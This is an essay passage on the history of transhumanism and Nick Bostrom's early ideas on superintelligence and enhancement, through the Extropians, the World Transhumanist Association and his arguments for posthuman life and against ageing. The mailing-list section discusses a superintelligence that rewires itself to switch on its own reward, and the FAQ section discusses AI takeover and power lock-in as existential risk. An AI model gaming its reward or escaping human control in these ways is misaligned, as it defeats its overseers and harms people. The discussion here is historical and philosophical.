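# Nick Bostrom, Transhumanism and the Origins of Arguments about Superintelligence and Human Enhancement

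## Transhumanism before 1998: its ideas, people and vocabulary

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their current biological limits. Its supporters hope to live much longer, think better and alter their bodies at will, and many also expect machines to become more intelligent than humans. British scientists worked out many of its themes between the world wars. In the 1990s a small movement, centred on California and active largely online, developed these themes into a doctrine and had its own magazine and mailing list.

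Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote to that mailing list while he was at the London School of Economics. He later directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005 to 2024 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. A history of those arguments begins with transhumanism because Bostrom and several others who shaped them tried out early versions among transhumanists. Transhumanists saw superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field) as one of several technologies that might transform the human species.

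Bostrom also wrote the best-known account of the movement's past, *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). He wrote it as a participant, so outside work is a useful check. Bohan (2018), in her doctoral thesis *A history of transhumanism*, supports his broad outline and also separates centuries of "proto-transhumanist" thought from the modern movements. Her support is slightly weaker evidence because Fairer Disputations, an online journal, lists her as a later employee of Bostrom's institute. Bell and Taillandier (2024), two political theorists at Cambridge, provide a sharper check in *Cosmos-Politanism*. They cover many of the same people and find a good deal of politics that Bostrom leaves out.

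### From Haldane to Drexler

The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* in 1923. He predicted that people would take control of their heredity, grow taller, healthier and cleverer, and gestate children in artificial wombs. He also predicted disgust, writing that every biological invention looks indecent and unnatural to people who have never heard of it.

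J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer, went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). Bell and Taillandier reconstruct a sequence in which a person first spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, which Bernal thought of as a larval stage. The person next gains new sense organs and limbs, and then artificial parts replace the remaining organs. Finally, people's brains link electrically into a group mind that outlives its members. Most of humanity would move to hollowed-out asteroids and leave the Earth to revert to nature.

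Bostrom treats the two men as scientific forecasters and doesn't mention their socialism. Both thought that society had to abolish capitalism on the way to transforming the species, and Bell and Taillandier treat this belief as central. Because most transhumanists of the 1990s were on the free-market right, someone who reads only Bostrom's history could assume that transhumanism naturally goes with those politics.

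Julian Huxley, a biologist, prominent eugenicist and the first director-general of UNESCO, proposed the word "transhumanism" in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) as a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole. Bostrom thinks Huxley was probably the first to use it, while Bell and Taillandier credit him only with making it popular. Huxley meant something more modest than later users did. He wrote of "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and he thought that travel to other planets lay in the remote future and that biology set firm limits on what humans could become.

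Max More, the British philosopher who led the movement of the 1990s, broke with that restraint. In 1990 he defined transhumanism in terms of continuing and accelerating the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form, a definition he repeated in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013). A "posthuman" is a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. "Human enhancement", which also covers more modest steps, is the use of technology to raise a person's capacities above the normal range rather than to cure illness. A drug that restores memory to a patient with dementia is a treatment, but it would be an enhancement if a healthy student took it.

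Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, dates from Robert Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* (1962). Ettinger reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures and that medicine keeps improving, so a body could be kept in liquid nitrogen until doctors had learned to repair both the freezing damage and whatever had killed the patient. Few people signed up. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and it became clear that ice crystals had caused massive damage to the cells. Ettinger's argument depends on future repair, and in 1962 he could not say how anyone would do it.

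In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler argued that engineers could build molecule-sized machines, "assemblers", that put atoms where their designers want them, and so manufacture almost anything. Coal differs from diamond, and a tumour from healthy tissue, in how the atoms are arranged. Molecular nanotechnology, as this is called, could make goods cheap, end most disease and repair frozen bodies, but it could also be used to manufacture enormous arsenals rapidly. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied that non-biological assemblers of this kind are impossible. Bostrom, who was sympathetic to Drexler's ideas, wrote in 2005 that no technical critique in print had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. He also conceded that little of the billions then being spent on "nanotechnology" had anything to do with Drexler's vision.

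Fereidoun Esfandiary, an Iranian-American writer who renamed himself FM-2030, came between Ettinger and Drexler. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he described the "transhuman" as a transitional human, on the way to posthumanity, and listed the signs as prostheses, plastic surgery, constant travel, no religion, and no attachment to the traditional family. Bostrom fairly remarks that nobody ever explained why plastic surgery and frequent air travel bring a person closer to posthumanity. Bell and Taillandier are most interested in FM-2030's expectation that computer networks would let everyone take part in decisions directly, which would make governments superfluous. Later libertarians admired this idea, though he had no particular love of capitalism either.

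One more technology belongs to the common stock. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. Bostrom breaks it into three steps:

1. Scan the brain finely enough, for instance by feeding thin slices of it into automated microscopes.
2. Reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, and add a computational model of how each type of neuron behaves.
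3. Run the whole structure on a powerful computer.

If mind uploading worked, the mind would exist as software, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether such a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The argument that later did most to connect transhumanism with AI came from outside the movement. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set it out in 1965, and it is short enough to give in full:

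1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. The first step is only a definition, and the next two are hard to dispute once somebody has built the machine. The argument depends mainly on the fourth. A machine that can improve on its own design might find each improvement harder than the last, or might have to wait for factories and experiments, so progress could be slow or level off. Good did not specify a rate of improvement. Bostrom's quotation cuts off the end of Good's sentence about the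 last invention, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had talked about ever faster technological change and an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, later tied the word to intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He asked whether people could avoid this and, if not, whether they could steer events so as to survive.

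Vinge's version is broader than Good's, which starts from one very capable machine. Vinge allowed for four routes: a computer with superhuman intelligence, a large network that "wakes up", an interface so close that user and computer together count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. In the last two, humans themselves become more intelligent, which helps explain why people who wanted to become posthuman could read a paper about the end of the human era with some excitement.

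Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, when no machine exceeded the best human minds in practically every field. But he had predicted only that "the technological means" would exist by then, and it is debatable when they arrived.

### The Extropians

Max More was born Max O'Connor. According to The Observer (1995), he became the first person in Europe to sign up to be frozen by the American cryonics company Alcor while he was a student at Oxford, then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Tom W. Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, and in 1988 they started a magazine, *Extropy*. They printed fifty copies of the first issue, according to a later history, *The Subculture*. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists seventeen issues up to 1996. A 1993 issue, whose contents are reproduced in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, included the roboticist Hans Moravec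 on "Pigs in cyberspace", Hal Finney on electronic cash, J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers, and More on transforming oneself.

The available evidence shows only that the two men founded the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the magazine, between 1990 and 1992. Bostrom gives 1992, but he was writing more than a decade later. *The Subculture* gives 1990, but it also counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's readers, and he died in February 1988, months before the first issue. *Report on the Meaning of Transhuman*, from the movement's present-day organisation, Humanity+, says that transhumanists "at Extropy Institute" set up the mailing list in 1991, which would rule out 1992 if the wording is exact. The Institute's own circular, *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), dates the magazine and the list but not the Institute. Even a member, Yudkowsky (1999), had to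 ask the list where he could find an account of the Institute's founding, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*.

"Extropy" was coined as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. More's circular defined it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, diversity, opportunity, and capacity for growth". These are things More approved of rather than a quantity anyone could measure, and Humanity+ says in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that he never intended "extropy" as a technical term.

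More first published the movement's creed, the Extropian Principles, in 1990 and kept revising it. Bostrom lists five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The version that Finney (1996) found among his old messages from 1991 lacked the last two and had "Cooperative Diversity" instead. By November 1997, Extropy Institute's *New Mission Statement and Information* had added self-ownership.

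Transhumanist politics rested on the idea of spontaneous order. More took the term from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it for order that arises from many people's separate decisions without anyone planning it, as prices do in a market. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that transhumanists want to remake themselves, that this will take powerful technologies and cause enormous social change, and that they should therefore consider limits on how they pursue it. He proposed respect for spontaneous order as the limit. This is an odd choice, because it constrains governments and planners much more than individuals who want to remake themselves.

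Bell and Taillandier found that some Extropians would have kept a minimal state, while most wanted private firms to take over defence, police and money. Tom Bell proposed a free community, Extropia, on the open sea, and More thought space settlements would suit utopia better than the Earth. The 1997 circular offered advice on smart drugs and life extension alongside articles on how to abolish income tax. Later, More softened his position and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

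Writers disagree about how much of More's philosophy came from Friedrich Nietzsche. Bostrom plays down the connection in his history, arguing that Nietzsche's "overman" was an ideal of personal and cultural growth for exceptional individuals, and that transhumanism has at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill. This may be true of Bostrom's own transhumanism, but More drew openly on Nietzsche and urged Extropians to realise the overman. Bohan, who reviewed the debate for her thesis, considers most of it "much ado about nothing" and thinks the two positions are compatible.

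### The mailing list

Bostrom calls the Extropians mailing list perhaps the most important thing the Institute produced, and his history is easy to believe on this point. The list opened in 1991, and Finney, a programmer and one of its steadiest contributors, joined that August. In its early years it was for paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders. More (1999) assured worried subscribers that an archive of that period existed, but the public archive begins in 1996, so claims about what the list discussed before then depend on people's memories.

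The regulars included Robin Hanson, a social scientist then at the California Institute of Technology; Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience student in Sweden; Finney; Bostrom; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, who later became one of the best-known people warning about AI. Some of them have kept up the discussion. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a recent online debate about AI between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the artist Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Institute.

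Extropians did not necessarily all share More's politics. In July 1996, More posted his Principles as the attitudes Extropians held in common. Hanson (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, doubted that they were, and guessed that members mainly shared technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future.

A thread from that autumn shows the list's mixture of zeal and doubt. On 30 November 1996 Yudkowsky asked for help with a form letter to introduce newcomers to the Singularity, an idea he expected to spread faster than "the Extropian culture" because it was smaller and easier to grasp. Finney (1996) replied by discussing the concept and its origin in Vinge's fiction. Within hours, Yudkowsky (1996) responded that everyone on the list knew all that, and that the question was how to package it. The next day a member signing as Twirlip of Greymist (1996) suggested that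 "Singularity" was a poetic term, no more accurate than "sunrise". Hanson (1996), in *Go "Old Farts" Go!*, was delighted that members had begun criticizing each other's forecasts.

Hanson (1998) collected comments on Vinge's idea from invited critics in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, then opened the debate to the list for two weeks that September, with Vinge taking part. Hanson and More both disputed Vinge's timing. Finney (1998) challenged the claim that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity, arguing that even if people are like ants to posthumans, ants can predict some of what humans do.

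On 28 January 1997, in the archived thread *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) asked members to imagine a superintelligence that completely understood its own workings and could change any of them. He called such a system "autopotent". If its builders motivated it with pleasure and pain, it would have no reason to do the work that earns the pleasure, because it could switch the pleasure on itself. Bostrom wondered whether an autopotent system could function at all, and suggested giving it an ultimate goal in the outside world instead of an internal one.

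On 3 February, Hanson (1997) proposed an alternative, which was to build a system that wants to do what it is told and wants to keep wanting that. He credited the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In another exchange, Bostrom refined his distinction. A system might value an internal state, such as pleasure, or an internal state with the right history, such as pleasure that comes from a virtuous act. The same division applies to states of the world. The history matters because a system that rewires itself gets the pleasure without the virtuous act.

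Bostrom also argued that once technology lets agents choose their own desires, what they want will depend on their higher-order desires, meaning their desires about what to desire. The long-run future would therefore depend chiefly on physical limits and on the higher-order desires of whoever holds most power when that technology arrives. A member who signed as Max M (1997) thought this pointed to a nearer danger. He worried more about ordinary human motives than about any machine's, and thought exponential growth in technology alone would be enough to empower extremists. By 22 July, Bostrom (1997) was more specific about whose wishes would count. He wrote that, arguably, the influential people in the society that builds the first superintelligence would determine the future of a growing region of space around the Earth.

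## The World Transhumanist Association and the search for academic respectability

In February 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that he was starting the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). His co-founder was David Pearce, a British utilitarian thinker. In *Announcement*, Bostrom offered free membership but above all sought volunteers for tasks such as designing a logo or setting up discussion archives. By late March, as Bostrom explained to a newcomer, any member could become a working "associate" by ticking a box on the membership form.

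Bostrom later gave two reasons for founding the association. He wanted an organisation for transhumanists of every political persuasion, whereas More's Extropians had a libertarian creed. He also wanted a more mature and academically respectable transhumanism, free from the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. Bostrom doesn't name the critics or say whether he agreed with them, but the Extropians' creed, adopted surnames and interest in cryonics made them easy to criticise as cultish.

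### Pearce's programme and Bostrom's interests

Pearce is a hedonistic utilitarian, who judges actions by the happiness and suffering they cause. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* he argues for abolishing suffering in humans and other animals, with drugs in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering later. He would then redesign all sentient beings to enjoy greater well-being than anyone has yet known, a project he calls "paradise engineering". Pain is useful because it makes people pull their hands out of fires, and a creature in constant bliss might have no reason to do anything. Pearce therefore proposes that "gradients of bliss" should motivate people instead. They would still feel better at some times than at others, which would give them a reason to prefer one action to another, but even their worst feelings would be pleasant.

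In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom (1998) listed ten prospects, starting with superintelligent machines and including paradise engineering and the extinction of intelligent life. His "Technology Postulate" claimed that several of these changes, or others equally profound, would become feasible within about seventy years. He insisted that this was a falsifiable hypothesis and not an article of faith, though it could not be falsified until about 2068. He also recommended Hanson's "idea futures", a market in which people bet on disputed scientific and technological claims, as a way for a society to improve its judgement.

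The two men worked closely. In 1998 Bostrom's web page was part of Pearce's site, and Pearce commented on a draft of the essay. But in a postscript of September 2001 Bostrom raised a difficulty for strict hedonists, who measure a life only by how it feels. Technology might give a person the feeling of being loved, he wrote, when that person wants to be loved by one particular human being. A strict hedonist can object to this illusion only if it makes somebody less happy, but Bostrom evidently thought it mattered anyway. He did not aim the point at Pearce, whose programme doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

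### The Transhumanist Declaration

Bostrom (1998) posted *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, a seven-clause draft, to the list on 27 March. Two days later Tom Bell, writing as "T0Morrow", doubted that the clauses were principles, since the first only made a prediction, and suggested calling the text a declaration. Bostrom agreed. In the draft he had also described transhumanism as "politically neutral", two clauses after attacking "unnecessary prohibitions" of technology. When a critic found his position confusing, Bostrom specified that transhumanism supported no particular party, politician or platform, although his new wording also listed the free market among the things most transhumanists believed in.

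On 7 April a member who signed as Yak Wax proposed a single principle, "to transcend every boundary that defines 'human'". Sandberg objected that this would make Scientologists transhumanists, which was awkward for a group that wanted to shed a reputation for cultishness. The next day, in *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) announced that a version was online that would "have to do for now". He also softened his own one-sentence definition. He used to tell people that humans "can and should" use technology to overcome their biological limits, but now preferred to call it "a good thing" to use rational methods to do so.

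*The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998) is credited to Doug Baily, Anders Sandberg and twenty others, with Bostrom listed last. The first twelve names are those of people Bostrom had thanked, in the same order, for comments on his March draft, so he probably wrote more of it than his place on the list suggests. The list also includes More, Bell and Vita-More. The WTA was therefore not much of a break with the Extropians, and many of the same people took part in both.

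The authors and later editors revised the text several times, and the board adopted the present eight clauses in March 2009. The table compares these with Bostrom's draft of 27 March 1998, which he revised before putting a Declaration online.

| | Draft, March 1998 | Adopted text, March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Extinction through a disaster or war involving advanced technologies would be tragic, and so would losing the benefits to "technophobia" and bans (clause 5) | Some realistic scenarios, drastic or subtle, lead to the loss of most or all of what people value (clause 3); reducing existential risks is an urgent priority that needs heavy funding (clause 5) |
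| Artificial minds | The limits of artificial intellects are among the things people may be able to change (clause 1) | The well-being of "any future artificial intellects" matters, as does that of humans and animals (clause 7) |
| Personal choice | People who wish to extend their capacities have a "moral right" to use technology to do so (clause 4) | The authors "favour" wide personal choice, including life extension, reproductive technologies and cryonics (clause 8) |
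| Politics | Transhumanism is neutral (clause 7) | Policy should respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere and consider future generations (clause 6) |

The term "existential risk" could hardly have appeared in 1998, because Bostrom introduced it in a 2002 paper, to mean a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He used it in the WTA's FAQ in 2003, and it was in the Declaration by March 2009. The content changed too. The draft balances the tragedy of extinction against the tragedy of banning useful things, and a separate clause recommends openness to new technology over prohibition. The 2009 text omits that clause and warns that "not all change is progress". *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay on transhumanist visions of the future, treats the reduction of existential risk as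 one of the movement's main narratives, alongside revolutionary change and gradual improvement through ethical enhancement. The 2009 Declaration combines the last two.

Neither text names artificial intelligence as a danger. The 2009 text warns "especially" about the misuse of new technologies, but a machine that pursues the wrong goals could do enormous harm without anyone misusing it.

Within days of the draft, Bostrom wrote a revised final clause that advocated the well-being of all sentience, whether in artificial intellects, humans, animals or possible extraterrestrials. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces concern for artificial minds back to philosophers such as Hilary Putnam, who wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, and to lawyers and futurists of the 1980s. But most of those earlier discussions were single articles that attracted few readers at the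 time, whereas the WTA made the welfare of artificial minds one of a movement's stated principles.

The Declaration has spread beyond the Extropians' mailing list. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* presents it as one of that group's two official position documents. According to the same page, the Declaration was drafted at a "gathering" of the WTA, but the archived messages show people drafting it by email.

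### The Transhumanist FAQ

Bostrom wrote the longer document, a set of questions and answers, to defend the ideas that the Declaration could only list. More than fifty people commented on drafts of the first version, from 1999. Pearce, More, Sandberg and Kathryn Aegis, an American feminist and disability rights activist, supplied ideas and substantial parts of the text. Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, wrote that close to a hundred people had contributed by then, and thanked Yudkowsky for editorial help with the whole revision. A later web edition, the *Transhumanist FAQ* (1999), also credits the sociologist James Hughes with inspiring the original. Bostrom thanked Hughes only for help with the 2003 revision, and his account is probably more reliable, since he was there.

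Bostrom used much of the FAQ to reassure readers. He explained that transhumanists do not claim to be transhuman already, and that transhumanism cannot determine what music people should like or whom they should marry. He condemned the coercive eugenics of the early twentieth century along with its racial and class assumptions. He thought it arguable, however, that parents have a moral responsibility to use safe genetic methods to benefit their children. He would leave that decision to their consciences and let the state intervene only in extreme cases, such as a clearly harmful modification.

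He conceded that enhancements might at first increase inequality by going to the wealthy, who would become cleverer and then wealthier still. He expected prices to fall, as they had for antibiotics and computers. If a society still found its inequalities unacceptable, he recommended progressive taxation and public services, including genetic enhancements covered by social security. This position differed sharply from the Extropians' libertarianism.

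This respectability had limits. Bostrom advised readers who hoped to become posthuman to live healthily, sign up for cryonics and save money for future treatments. He also repeated the cryonicists' joke that being frozen is the second worst thing that can happen to you.

The answer on superintelligence distinguishes two kinds. "Weak" superintelligence is a human mind that runs faster, such as an upload on a computer a thousand times faster than a brain. "Strong" superintelligence is better in kind, as human thought is better than a dog's, which no amount of speed would make equivalent to a human intellect. Bostrom doubted that the distinction was sharp, because a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle work out anything a computer can.

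Bostrom reported that many transhumanists expected superintelligence before 2050. He thought it quite likely that computers would match the brain's processing power within a couple of decades, but found the software much harder to predict. He considered superintelligence an existential risk because one with goals indifferent or hostile to human welfare could cause human extinction, while one that served only its programmers, or the company that paid for it, could permanently shut nearly everybody else out of a posthuman future. He thought it "unduly optimistic" to put the total chance of existential disaster, from all causes, below 20 per cent. He admitted that any such estimate is partly subjective, and he showed no calculation.

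In the FAQ, Bostrom also argued for haste. About 150,000 people die every day, so a week's delay in life extension means a million more deaths, and he concluded that at least some fields should move as fast as possible. To reconcile this with his warnings, he proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. The policy works only if people can tell the two apart, and superintelligence belongs in both groups. Bostrom listed it among the gravest risks, and he also wanted it to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help to control nanotechnology but not the other way round.

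### James Hughes and democratic transhumanism

For its first few years the WTA was an informal group that existed mostly online. It became more formal after Bostrom, who was teaching at Yale, met in 2001 with Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Connecticut, and Mark Walker, a Toronto philosopher who edited the association's journal. The members elected Hughes secretary, and the association adopted a constitution, registered as a non-profit and built up local groups in many countries. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, according to Bostrom, and volunteers did all the work.

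Hughes gave the movement a second political philosophy. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that people's politics vary along a third dimension, "biopolitics", as well as the familiar economic and cultural ones. It runs from transhumanists to "bioconservatives", who oppose using technology to alter or extend basic human capacities. Hughes's "democratic transhumanism" keeps the Extropians' liberal views on culture but replaces their free-market economics with social democracy. He argued that the best posthuman future requires that technologies be safe, that everyone have access to them, and that individuals control their own bodies. The first two requirements give governments a large role in regulating the technologies and providing access to them.

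Haldane and Bernal were socialists, which supports Hughes's main point that transhumanism does not commit anyone to free markets. His model also explains why religious conservatives and left-wing environmentalists, who agree on little else, both opposed the genetic modification of humans. But it may treat its three dimensions as more independent than they are. Bostrom observed that hardly anyone combined transhumanism with cultural conservatism, and he could not tell whether the two conflict or whether nobody had seriously tried. As an example of what a culturally conservative transhumanist might support, he suggested a drug that helps couples stay together.

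Safety and bodily freedom can also conflict. A regulator that keeps a risky enhancement off the market overrides people who would gladly take the risk, and an Extropian would side with those people. Such disagreements also arose within the WTA. The journalist William Saletan reported in 2006 that a struggle between libertarians and the liberal left had broken out there in 2004, and it left the association leaning to the centre-left.

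### The journal, the think tank and Humanity+

The WTA published a scholarly online periodical, the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk and his history of the movement appeared there. Between 2003 and 2005 he also published papers in *Philosophical Quarterly*, the *Journal of Value Inquiry* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Acceptance by editors outside the movement is better evidence than publication in its own journal that philosophers had begun to take transhumanist questions seriously. In 2004 a non-profit think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, joined the network to promote "the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities".

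By March 2009 the WTA had dropped "transhumanist" from its name and become Humanity+. Bostrom had been moving away from campaigning for some years. In his 1998 essay he mocked "biofundamentalists" and "so-called ethical experts" who wanted to ban whatever seemed unnatural. In the 2001 postscript he accepted that the public's fear of transhumanism partly reflected a legitimate concern that people might lose the things they value most while pursuing improvements. He wrote that publicity had been the main challenge in 1998, but that he now cared more about details, obstacles and risks. His Oxford institute later gave him a university base for that work. He had not disowned the creed he had helped to write, however, since the 2011 reprint of his history of transhumanism ends with the full text of the 2009 Declaration.

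## Whether becoming posthuman would be good, and the objection from human dignity

In 2002, Bostrom sent the Extropians' mailing list a draft of a new paper and told members that he had written it for professional ethicists (Bostrom 2002, *A Transhumanist Perspective on Genetic Enhancements*). Many people on the list already hoped to become posthuman, but ethicists would want to know why anyone should. Bostrom gave his reasons in a series of papers over the next six years. His best-known opponents were Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, and Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on the council. They and others argued that enhancement threatened human dignity.

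### A larger space of possible lives

In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom made the chance to explore posthuman ways of living the core value of transhumanism. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, later put the argument more formally:

1. People with present human capacities can live, think and feel only in a certain range of ways.
2. Posthumans could live in a vastly larger range of ways, because longer lives leave room for more courses of life and greater minds can hold more thoughts and emotions.
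3. Apart from a lack of imagination, nobody has a reason to suppose that the smaller range contains all the best ways of living.
4. So the larger range probably contains some very great values that humans cannot now reach.

Bostrom illustrates the argument with a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage comes down from the ridge and describes plains, lakes and forests stretching to the horizon. Nobody has surveyed this land, but it is reasonable to suppose that such a large area holds valuable resources. *Human Genetic Enhancements* (Bostrom, 2003) compares humans to chimpanzees, which lack the brainpower to understand what it is like to be human. Humans may be just as unable to understand what it is like to be posthuman.

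The conclusion is hard to deny because it is modest. A vastly larger range of lives presumably includes many more ways to be miserable, and Bostrom accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The size of the range doesn't help anyone find the good ones. The villagers can also walk home if they dislike the plains, but someone who has altered her own desires may not want to go back even if the change has made her life worse. In 2003 Bostrom advised exploring carefully and in small steps.

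To explain why humans should care about values they cannot appreciate, Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory that something is a value for a person if she would want to want it once she knew it perfectly and thought about it clearly. Some posthuman goods may therefore already be values for people today, even though they don't yet know what those goods are like. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman*, objects that Bostrom's case needs a universal foundation for valuing and cannot get one, which leaves posthumanity an "unintelligible concept with no moral force". This objection is serious for the remotest possibilities, such as emotions that no brain has yet produced, but much weaker for fifty more years of good health, which anyone can understand.

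### Health, thought and feeling

The 2008 paper concentrates on three capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether becoming posthuman is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so a reader could accept both claims and still support banning the technology.

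Bostrom gives the most evidence about health. Economists estimate how much people value their lives from choices such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous work, and one review put the figure for American workers at about $7 million. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, 40.8 per cent would not give up any time in exchange for excellent health, and 27.8 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. Bostrom thinks the old can judge better than the young whether another year is worth having. He compares them to people with paraplegia, most of whom find their lives worth living, although many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic.

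Bostrom also cites a survey in which only 27 per cent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or beyond, though 64 per cent of them thought a strict regime of diet and exercise would be worth it to reach that age. He suspects that people treat the first question as a mind game and the second as a practical choice. A simpler explanation is that respondents were told to answer the first question based on their own expectations of old age, while the second described a way of life they would associate with good health. On either explanation, the 27 per cent figure is poor evidence that people want to die at the usual age.

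None of this evidence comes from people who lived to posthuman ages. The longest-lived person on record, Jeanne Calment, died at 122 and had declined a good deal by then. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually bore anyone whose character stayed the same. Bostrom agrees that people would have to keep growing mentally to avoid repetition in a very long life, and he points out that people able to live for centuries would not be obliged to do so.

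On cognition, Bostrom argues that talented people want further improvement at least as much as everyone else does. A gifted musician, for example, usually practises more than someone with no ear for music. If people who already have a capacity are the best judges of what more of it is worth, then more of it still seems valuable near the top of the human range, and it would be odd if it stopped being valuable exactly there. Bostrom admits that he is relying on anecdote and personal observation. He also notes that musicians may have become good because they cared more about music to begin with, in which case their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what musical ability would be worth to others.

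Emotion is a harder case, because people disagree about which emotional characters are better. Bostrom suggests that humans may lack whole emotions they would prize if they had them, just as children cannot see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love. He borrows Pearce's suggestion that gradients of pleasure could guide behaviour as pain and pleasure do now, but takes no firm position on whether such minds are possible.

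Bostrom concedes that wanting something does not make it desirable, and he presents his argument as defeasible. *One Danger of Biomedical Enhancements* gives a reason to take this concession seriously, citing research showing that people predict badly what will make them happy and often buy things whose pleasure fades quickly. This objection does not apply to the old patients, who were judging lives they already had. But when Bostrom asks his readers to imagine a 170-year-old with new art forms and music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, they have to predict whether such a life would make them happy, which is the kind of prediction people get wrong.

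Bostrom made the same appeal in the form of fiction in "Letter from Utopia". A possible posthuman writes to present-day humans and begins by asking whether they have ever known a moment of bliss, perhaps in love or at worship (Qualia Computing's *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media* reproduces the opening). In an extract on the blog In the Medieval Middle (2007), the posthuman challenges them "to grow up" and acquire the capacities that life in Utopia requires. The letter is persuasive only to the extent that a reader's best moments fairly represent what a redesigned mind could feel all the time.

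### The dragon and ageing

Bostrom (2002) made his most popular case against ageing in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, which the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published in 2005. A dragon demands ten thousand people every evening, and later a hundred thousand. It always takes the old. The king builds a railway to deliver them, and managing the dragon costs a seventh of the economy, the share the United States then spent on health care. Priests offer comfort, scholars say that nobody can kill the dragon, and the king goes to war against tigers and rattlesnakes instead.

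Eventually a researcher studying the dragon shows that a composite material can pierce its scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality declares that a finite life is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. Bostrom took these phrases, mostly verbatim, from writers such as Kass. A small boy answers that the dragon is bad and that he wants his granny back. The kingdom spends twelve years building a missile that kills the dragon, and the king asks in despair why they started so late.

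The argument behind the story has three steps:

1. The people in the fable have compelling moral reasons to kill the dragon.
2. The human situation with regard to ageing is "ethically isomorphic" to theirs, meaning that it has the same morally relevant structure.
3. So humans have compelling moral reasons to end ageing.

Few readers will dispute the first step, so the argument depends on the second. The fable does work as a test of consistency. Someone who says that ageing is natural, or that death gives life meaning, has to explain why the same reasons sound monstrous when used to excuse the dragon, so neither reason is enough on its own.

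But Bostrom wrote the fable so that the only downsides to killing the dragon are the money, the effort and some accidents along the way. The old people it eats are as vigorous as the young, and killing it doesn't change anyone's body. Ageing is a set of processes inside the body, so stopping it means altering the body of everyone who wants to benefit. It could also change how long people hold on to jobs and power, and how many children a society can support. Bostrom raises overpopulation only at the end, and leaves it for the long-lived people of the fable to solve. The story also can't show that stopping ageing is possible. Bostrom says scientists had not agreed on whether it was possible even in principle.

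The fable makes a much better case for starting early than for hurrying at the end. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist offers to fire the missile early. The king refuses, because a miss would set the project back by about four years. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, 700,000 people would die during a week's wait, and about 146 million during a four-year setback. Waiting is therefore right if another week of checks cuts the chance of failure by more than about half a percentage point.

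### Height, health and the rat race

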